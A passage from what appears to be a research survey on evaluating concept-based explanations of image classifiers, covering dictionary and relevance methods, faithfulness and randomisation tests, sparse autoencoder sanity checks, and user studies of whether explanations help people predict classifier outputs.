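$$R_k = \sum_i \frac{h_k v_{ik}}{x_i}\, R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, $x_i$ is its brightness, $v_{ik}$ is the brightness of atom $k$ at that pixel, and the sum covers the pixels that are not black.

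In the four-pixel example, the classifier's score before conversion to a probability is $2 \times 1 - 2 \times 0 = 2$, all of it due to the fourth pixel. The atom covering this pixel therefore has a relevance of 2, and the atom covering the first two pixels has a relevance of 0, although their coefficients are equal. The faint mark would also rank first, despite its small coefficient.

The method cannot give relevance to an atom that the dictionary lacks. If the four-pixel dictionary had no atom for the fourth pixel, that pixel and all the relevance would end up in the residual. The same would happen to the snow if the dictionary had no snow atom for the classifier that recognised foxes by the snow. The mediator could still rank the ears above the tail, and the interrogator would not know that neither mattered much. Reporting how much relevance the residual received would be a useful warning.

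The method also loses the advantage of working with any classifier, and it depends on how well relevance propagation works. Apicella and colleagues describe relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy while producing different explanations.

### The comparison with LIME

In 2022, Apicella and colleagues published a more general version that replaces the dictionary with other ways of encoding a picture. They compared this version with LIME using patches instead of atoms. Both methods ranked the same patches, so only the rankings differed. They used the same test as in their comparison with Explanation Maximization, overwriting the highest-ranked patches first and averaging the fall in the classifier's score over all the steps. A larger average fall means the ranking put patches that mattered to the classifier nearer the top.

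| Method | 100 photographs of animals and vehicles | 50 photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Relevance, one set of patches | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Relevance, large patches divided into smaller ones | 0.732 | 0.661 |

These differences are very large, yet the paper's conclusion describes the performance as "comparable" to LIME's. LIME's scores are also suspiciously low. Overwriting enough patches should ruin any picture, so even a random order should produce a substantial average fall if the test runs to the end. Either the test stopped early or something went wrong with LIME's rankings. The results favour the new method, but its lead seems implausibly large.

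In a more persuasive example, the classifier mislabelled a dog in a wig as a poodle, and the method's explanation pointed to the wig. Explaining mistakes is a good test because people's expectations about the right answer don't help make the explanation look convincing.

At other times the group treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. In 2020 they preferred their explanations to LIME's partly because theirs highlighted a hummingbird and ignored the twigs behind it, which was closer to what a person would expect. But the classifier may have used the twigs. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021) reported in *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features* that the sky ranked second in the explanations for a flamingo and a pelican. Few people would give the sky as a reason for calling a bird a flamingo, but if the ranking is right, the interrogator has learned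 something important about the classifier.

### Where the atoms should come from

Apicella and colleagues in Naples learn their atoms from pictures, independently of the classifier, while most newer methods learn them from the classifier's activations. The Naples group defends its choice by warning of an "unsafe short-circuit" when concepts come from the classifier they are supposed to explain, because an unreliable classifier may produce false concepts that look sensible to people.

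People can misname an atom learned from activations. If an atom responds to snow but its strongest examples all show foxes in snow, people will probably call it "fox". But an interrogator still has good reason to want a classifier's false concepts in the explanation. If the classifier has confused foxes with snow, a dictionary of animal parts will hide the confusion.

A dictionary learned from pictures can also miss small details that matter to the classifier. In NMF, leaving out a mark of four fully bright pixels adds 4 to the squared error, while leaving out a garment that covers 400 such pixels adds 400. When the number of atoms is limited, NMF is unlikely to use one for the mark, even if the classifier's output depends entirely on it.

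Learning from activations doesn't fully solve this, because the algorithm may still leave out a small part of the activations that has a large effect on the answer. *FACE* (2025) therefore applies NMF to activations but adds a penalty if the classifier's predictions change when the reconstructed activations replace the original ones. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

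where $p_c$ is the original probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ is the probability after reconstruction. If the classifier originally gave 0.9 to "fox" and 0.1 to "dog", and now gives 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.23. If nothing changes, it is 0. On three collections of images, the resulting concepts scored better than those of existing methods on both faithfulness and sparsity, although these are the developers' own results.

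Even when atoms are learned from a classifier's activations, an interrogator who receives only one set of them can't assume that the classifier works with exactly those atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same autoencoder twice on the same network and data may yield different concepts. Two different sets could both describe the network correctly.

Some confusions remain regardless of where the atoms come from. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an algorithm that only aims to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every fox in the collection stands in snow, the algorithm may produce a single atom for fox and snow. Separating them would require pictures of foxes on grass.

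### Removing atoms

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the atoms it marks as important and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two versions of this test, one in which removing the highest-ranked atoms should change the answer and one in which keeping only those atoms should preserve it.

It is hard to decide what counts as removal. If a mediator sets the coefficients of the sleeve atoms to zero in a picture of a T-shirt, the result looks like a vest, which is realistic and a fair test of whether the sleeves mattered. If it removes the body of the shirt instead, only two sleeves remain on a dark background, and the classifier's answer may change because the picture is strange rather than because the classifier relied on the body.

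*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* lists methods researchers have used to remove a concept, such as painting its pixels grey, filling the gap with a plausible background, switching off some of the network's weights or setting its coefficient to zero. The paper considers removal tests unreliable because none of these methods guarantees that the concept disappears completely while everything else stays the same. It instead proposes calculating the classifier's answer from the explanation alone. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept in the picture by the concept's stated importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the classifier's actual score. This calculation is simple enough to resemble what a reader of the explanation might do.

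The paper tested measures of faithfulness on three explanations whose quality was known in advance. The first was perfect, because it used the weights of the classifier's final layer. The second kept the first one's concepts but gave them random importances, and the third was entirely random. The table shows the error that each measure gave. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities and those calculated from the explanation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

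| How the measure calculates the answer | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an extra trained network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| By reconstructing the activations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| By adding up weighted concepts | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The first two measures came from earlier research. The measure that uses an extra network scored a random explanation far above a perfect one. The measure based on reconstruction did not detect that the importances were random, because it doesn't use them. The Naples method has the same gap, since a picture can be reconstructed perfectly from coefficients that don't show what mattered for the classification.

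The paper then used the weighted sum to test seven methods on a classifier for 101 kinds of objects, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. The NMF method had an error of 0.628, even though people had recognised its concepts better than those from PCA and it predicted the classifier's top choice 98.9% of the time.

One reason for such errors is that most of the methods learn separate concepts for each class. To calculate the score for "chair" on a picture of a fox, they have to describe the fox with concepts learned only from chairs. The Naples group's separate dictionaries for each kind of clothing have the same weakness, which would matter most for contrastive explanations. The test is limited to the classifier's final layer, where adding up weighted concepts is natural. It would not fairly assess methods that explain earlier layers.

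### Replacing the classifier with a random one

If an explanation depends on what a classifier has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test of this in 2018. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes how they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the deepest to the shallowest, and compared the heat maps before and after. They warned that a map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the classifier. An edge detector, for example, would draw a neat outline of a fox, and the outline would stay the same however much of the classifier was randomized.

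The test is still in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the point that a method explains nothing about a network if it gives the same output when the weights are random. Passing the test is not enough to show that an explanation is true, because an explanation can change with the network and still be wrong.

The Naples papers don't report this test for Explanation Maximization, but the four-pixel example suggests how the method could fail. A second classifier could assign the probability $\sigma(2x_2 - 2x_3)$, so that it responds to the second pixel instead of the fourth. With a distance weight of 0.3 and no sparseness term, the search returns the coefficients (1, 1, 0) for both classifiers, although they use different pixels. Relevance propagation would assign all the relevance to a different atom for each classifier.

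Randomising a classifier's weights can change atoms learned from its activations, but not the Naples group's atoms, which the group learns without the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this test for CRAFT, which applies NMF to a classifier's activations. When the network's weights were random, the concepts for "chain saw" looked drastically different and mostly reflected the distribution of colours. CRAFT therefore passed the test, though the random network still yielded concepts of a sort, because the colours are present in the pictures themselves.

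### Random networks and random atoms

The same effect is a serious problem for tests of understandability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random parameters. A language model then labelled a sample of atoms, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, one of the label-based tests of understandability.

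In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the random networks' atoms scored about as well as the trained networks'. The scoring method did not give high scores to everything, since scores fell to around chance when each word got new random numbers every time it appeared.

A likely explanation is that text already has a structure that a random network preserves. If the network always converts the word "fox" into the same numbers, an autoencoder can learn an atom for "fox", and a labeller can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues found that atoms from random networks often responded to only one or a few words. In trained networks, atoms from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score didn't capture this difference. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary has learned something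 from a trained network, not that dictionaries learn nothing from trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but made parts of the dictionary random. In one version, each atom could move only a limited distance from a random starting direction. These dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability and 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for fully trained ones. They also worked as well as fully trained dictionaries for editing the network's knowledge, for example making it place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

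Atoms in that version could still be partly learned. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, which allows an atom to turn by about 37 degrees, so an atom could combine 0.8 parts random direction with 0.6 parts learned direction. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction dropped to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning good directions therefore helps, but the interpretability score is barely affected by how much of an atom is random.

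In a separate experiment, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check whether dictionaries recovered them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. So a dictionary can reconstruct its data fairly well from the wrong atoms. This also matters for the Naples group, which chose its dictionaries partly by how accurately they reconstruct pictures.

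Both studies concern language models, and their results may not fully apply to images. But they show that people, or models used in their place, can understand atoms that reveal little about what a network has learned.

### How the choice of pictures changes the explanation

An explanation can also depend on the pictures used to produce it. Many methods test a finished classifier on a probe dataset, a separate collection in which people have labelled concepts such as "bed" or "sky". Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with the same methods but two different probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts often had little in common:

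| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The classifier was the same in both columns, so the differences come from the collections. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A method that labels individual neurons also gave 60 of the 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. It labelled one neuron "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

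They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. The Naples group's experiments meet this condition because the dictionaries and the classifier were applied to the same digits and clothes. The problem would return if someone used a dictionary learned from catalogue pictures to explain a classifier trained on street photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts in an explanation are easier to detect than the class they explain. A classifier that recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs should be good at recognising bathtubs. They trained simple detectors on a network's features and measured how reliably the detectors ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it, adjusting for how common each concept was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour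 and 65.9% for the species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that supposedly explained them scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet").

The researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is slightly too strong, because weak evidence can add up. If nine independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. A classifier could therefore recognise bathrooms reliably from parts that it detects poorly. Still, an explanation that lists "bathtub" suggests that the classifier has recognised a bathtub, and these results give good reason to doubt that.

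A designer could run a similar check on atoms learned from pictures by training detectors to predict, from the classifier's activations, how much of each atom a picture contains. If even a good detector failed for some atom, the classifier probably didn't use that atom, and the mediator could leave it out. A detector's success would be weaker evidence that the classifier used the atom, since the activations may encode a sleeve that has no effect on the classifier's answer.

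## Whether the explanation helps the person who asked

People can recognise every atom in a true explanation and still learn nothing they can use. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to show people all of it and give them a task that uses it. The right task depends on why the person asked. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, while a doctor wants to know whether to accept a diagnosis.

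### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation. At the least demanding level, researchers use no human subjects and calculate a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of atoms it contains. At the next level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting a classifier's answers. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers at this level to compare a system's explanations with explanations written by people, which is a harder test than comparing them with no explanation.

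They consider proxies most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of explanation in question. A method that produces sparser explanations is an improvement only if sparser explanations are better for people. The three criteria need such validation, since the 2019 and 2020 papers report no user study.

A study at the highest level would also need a different classifier. The Naples group worked with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give sorting mail by postal code, which involves reading digits, as an example of a task that needs no explanation.

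Many researchers rely on their own impressions, as the group did. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that look convincing. Another 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies recruited experts in the relevant field, or about one in twenty of all the papers reviewed.

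### The criteria among twelve properties and 41 metrics

The same review lists twelve properties of a good explanation. One is compactness, which means the same as in the Naples criteria. Understandability is closest to "covariate complexity", which is about whether people can understand the features the explanation uses. It also overlaps with "context", which is about the needs of the particular user. "Correctness" and "completeness" cover faithfulness. Locality has no counterpart among the twelve.

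*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected automatic metrics from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 types and assigned these to seven goals. One goal, "parsimony", combines compactness with part of understandability, because it favours a few high-level concepts over many detailed ones. Locality is not one of the goals, but one type of metric, which includes measuring the smallest box that encloses the highlighted part of a picture, comes close to it. The paper found two publications with metrics of this type and 51 that measured an explanation's size. Size may be a popular measure more because it is easy to count than because it is important.

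For each criterion, the table lists a common proxy and a test with people. The human test for locality is a suggestion based on datasets in which people have marked the parts of birds.

| Criterion | Proxy | Test with people | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | how consistently an atom matches one labelled concept | matching or naming the atom | whether people can use the atom to work out the classifier's answer |
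| Locality | area of the smallest box around the atom | marking where in a picture the atom applies | whether the classifier also used the arrangement of the parts |
| Compactness | number of atoms | reading time and errors as explanations grow | whether people needed an atom that the mediator left out |

Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that a metric may stop being reliable evidence once a method optimises it. Explanation Maximization rewards sparse coefficients, so sparse coefficients in its results show only that the search worked. They conclude that automatic scores cannot replace human judgements of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful.

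### The prediction test

The most common way to test a whole explanation is to ask people to predict the classifier's output. In forward simulation, they do this for a given input, and a prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, someone who has understood that a classifier recognises foxes by the snow should predict "fox" for a husky in the snow.

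In counterfactual simulation, people work out how a change to the input would affect the model's answer. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses forward and counterfactual simulation to compare two kinds of explanation. After ten rounds of forward simulation, participants had ten rounds in which they chose one attribute and changed it as little as possible to get a different answer, which is close to what a rejected loan applicant needs to do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models give for their own answers.

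People can pass a prediction test without using the explanation if they know the right answer and the classifier is usually right. Anyone who recognises a sandal, for example, will predict the label "sandal". Researchers can prevent this by choosing pictures that the classifier often gets wrong, or a task that people know nothing about.

The explanation may also give the answer away. With the Naples group's separate dictionaries for clothes, a person who saw pieces of sandals during the test could predict the answer "sandal" without knowing how the classifier works. The solution is to show explanations while people are learning and remove them for the test.

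### Anchors and confident mistakes

One of the earlier prediction studies shows that two explanations of similar length can have very different effects. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compared the researchers' earlier method, LIME, which gives each word or attribute a weight, with a new method that gives a rule called an anchor. An anchor almost guarantees the classifier's answer, for instance that a review containing both "not" and "bad" will be classified as positive. With LIME, a person might see a positive weight for "not" and wrongly expect "not good" to be classified as positive too.

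The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning. They predicted the answers of several systems, and could say "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. In one task, the system answered questions about a picture. Multiplying the share of questions that people attempted by the share of attempts that were right gives roughly these results:

| Explanation seen | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
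|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 15% | 60% |
| LIME | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Anchor | 30% | 2% | 68% |

With LIME, people were confident enough to answer more often, and they got more right but also made twice as many mistakes. With an anchor, they answered less often and were almost always right. They took 5.4 seconds per prediction with an anchor, compared with 8.6 with LIME and 18.7 without an explanation.

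The advantage of anchors varied by task. In a task about reoffending, people were right on 98% of their attempts after one explanation of either kind. After a second explanation, this fell to 73% with LIME and 96% with anchors. In a task about income, a second explanation raised accuracy to 90% with LIME and lowered it to 87% with anchors, leaving the two about equal.

LIME explanations had at most five terms, anchors had one to five, and both used the same kinds of units, so they were about equally compact and understandable. The main difference was that an anchor makes clear when it applies, which none of the three criteria requires. An interrogator who receives a tail, two ears and a nose doesn't learn whether the classifier needed all of them, or whether it would label any other picture containing them "fox".

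### Heat maps for wolves, leaves and foxes

A much larger study removed the explanations before the test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying, most groups also saw heat maps made with one of six methods. About 240 people per task passed the screening.

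In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. For the husky and fox tasks, the researchers chose pictures so that half the classifier's answers were wrong. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions, for people without heat maps and for three of the six methods.

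| Heat map seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heat maps helped a great deal when the classifier relied on the background, because people only needed to know where to look. They also helped with the leaves, but none of the six methods improved people's predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because the highlighted regions look so similar in the two species.

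The result supports the Naples group's complaint that heat maps show where to look but not what matters there. The study did not test atoms, so it doesn't show that they would do better. Explanations made of concepts have had modest results so far. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people did only slightly better with eight concepts than with example pictures (64.8% against 60.0%), and volunteers using AtomEx's scorecards did only about ten points better than guessing.

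The researchers also examined whether a heat map's simplicity or faithfulness predicted its usefulness. They measured simplicity by how far the map's image file could be compressed. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the result for the leaves was inconclusive. Faithfulness, measured by a removal test, did not predict usefulness, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. This last result is hard to interpret because the six methods produce maps that differ in many ways at once, so a faithful map may also be cluttered.

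### Changing only the faithfulness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the classifier. They drew jagged curves and added either a peak or a valley to each, covering 15% of its length. The invented classifier put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The rest of each curve had ups and downs of similar size, so people could hardly find the decisive part without help.

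The explanation was a highlighted stretch of the curve. For some participants it covered exactly the right place. For others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that place, and changed nothing else about it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. The highlight stayed visible in the test, but it could not reveal the class because peaks and valleys occurred equally often in every position. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

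| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the answers right. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the drop to 70% is clear. The further drop to 55% is not meaningful. In the last two groups, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly.

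All four versions highlighted a single short stretch, so they were equally local and compact. Yet a moderate loss of faithfulness made them almost useless. Tests of the three criteria therefore have to control for faithfulness, or its effects may hide those of the criteria.

Even when the explanation was perfectly faithful and highlighted exactly the right place, many people still performed close to chance, while others did very well.

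### What people's ratings are worth

Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for testing them, though it is much easier. In Baer and colleagues' study, people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct. When a highlight was misplaced, people who rated the explanation well predicted no better than those who didn't.

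In the anchors study, students' ratings did favor the more effective method, with 21 of the 26 preferring anchors. Individuals were less reliable judges of their own performance. Two students said they would be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with an AI adviser. Some saw only its suggested move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards. At the end, everyone rated the quality of the explanations in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. With the more accurate of two advisers, the average score was 0.78 among people who had seen the concepts and 0.74 among people who had seen no explanations. Because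 these scores are so close, researchers can't learn much about understandability from the questionnaire.

Seeing the concepts improved people's play. With the accurate adviser, people chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw concepts and 84.6% when they didn't. With a less accurate adviser, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined improvement is barely statistically significant, and each group had only about 13 people.

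### Accepting wrong answers

An explanation can also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people tend to accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts.

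*HIVE* (2021), a framework for evaluating visual explanations with people, uses separate tasks to test whether explanations persuade people and whether they help them. The agreement task measures confirmation bias, here the tendency to believe a prediction because it comes with an explanation. In the distinction task, people see four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and have to pick the correct prediction. An explanation method that makes every prediction look reasonable would do badly on this task.

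Furby and colleagues also studied experts. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten pictures of skin growths as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless growth. They saw a model's diagnosis and the concepts it had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale". The model was right about seven of the ten pictures, and the participants did better, at 78.3%. But since there were only two possible diagnoses, the reported figures imply that they accepted roughly half of the model's wrong diagnoses and about nine in ten of its right ones.

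The participants could also change a concept and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis for 65.6% of the pictures where they did this and 81.8% of the others. The researchers think that experimenting with the concepts helped people trust the model to the right degree, but the participants may also have experimented when they already doubted the diagnosis. Because everyone saw both the diagnosis and the concepts, the study cannot show whether the concepts made wrong diagnoses more persuasive, or whether the experts would have made the same mistakes alone.

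*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations made of bird parts, separately measures how well people predict which species the classifier will name and how well they identify the bird correctly. The right answers to these two tasks differ when the classifier is wrong. Participants also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, averaging 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. Their confidence was therefore some guide to their accuracy, which matters because people need to notice when they should not rely on an explanation.

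### An experiment on the criteria themselves

A direct test of the criteria would vary understandability, locality and compactness separately while keeping every explanation equally faithful. Existing studies provide parts of the design. Baer and colleagues show how to control faithfulness by inventing the classifier, and Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts.

The pictures could show invented insects with nine groups of marks, each made of four identical small shapes. Three of the groups count, each towards one of two species, and the classifier names the species with the majority. The other six groups have no effect. A given shape always counts in the same way. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they can make every explanation completely true. The explanations would differ in three respects:

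- **Understandability:** the shapes are familiar, such as stars and keys, or unfamiliar squiggles of the same size.
- **Locality:** the four shapes in a group are close together or spread over the whole insect.
- **Compactness:** the explanation shows only the three groups that count, or all nine, with the other six correctly marked as having no effect.

These choices give eight combinations. The first two choices also change the pictures, and people might find stars easier to learn than squiggles even without an explanation, so each of the four kinds of picture needs a control group that sees only the classifier's answers. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points between two groups. The twelve groups would therefore need 600 people. A matching test beforehand should confirm that people recognise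 the familiar shapes more easily, and that spreading the shapes out doesn't make them harder to recognise.

Participants would study 20 pictures with explanations, then predict the classifier's answers to 20 more without explanations. For another ten pictures, they would choose one group of marks to replace so that the classifier's answer changed. The researchers would record accuracy and time, and ask participants how clear the explanations were.

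A last stage would measure reliance on wrong answers. Participants learn that one of the shapes that count is really dirt on the camera lens. They then see ten more answers, three of which are wrong because the dirt decided the majority. All but the control groups also see explanations. Participants can accept each answer or give up a small part of their payment to check it. A good explanation should lead them to check the three wrong ones.

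| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Explanations improve predictions more with familiar shapes than with squiggles | Understandability makes explanations more useful, beyond making the pictures easier |
| Explanations help equally whether the shapes are close together or spread out | Locality is not needed for its own sake, and the 2020 description was right to leave it out |
| People predict equally well with three groups and nine, but take longer with nine | Compactness saves effort and does not improve understanding |
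| Familiar shapes help only in short explanations | The criteria work together, and testing them one at a time would miss this |
| Clarity ratings rise but predictions do not improve | The criteria describe what people like |
| People accept more of the wrong answers than the control groups do | Explanations that meet the criteria can persuade people when they should be warning them |

The test of compactness is mild because people can skip groups marked as having no effect. A classifier that used all nine groups would provide a harder test, but its answers would also be harder to predict without an explanation, so it would need its own control groups.

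Even a clear result would come from testing ordinary people on invented insects. The next step would be to repeat the comparison with people who have a reason to ask for an explanation, such as dermatologists or loan applicants, and add a group that receives explanations written by a person.
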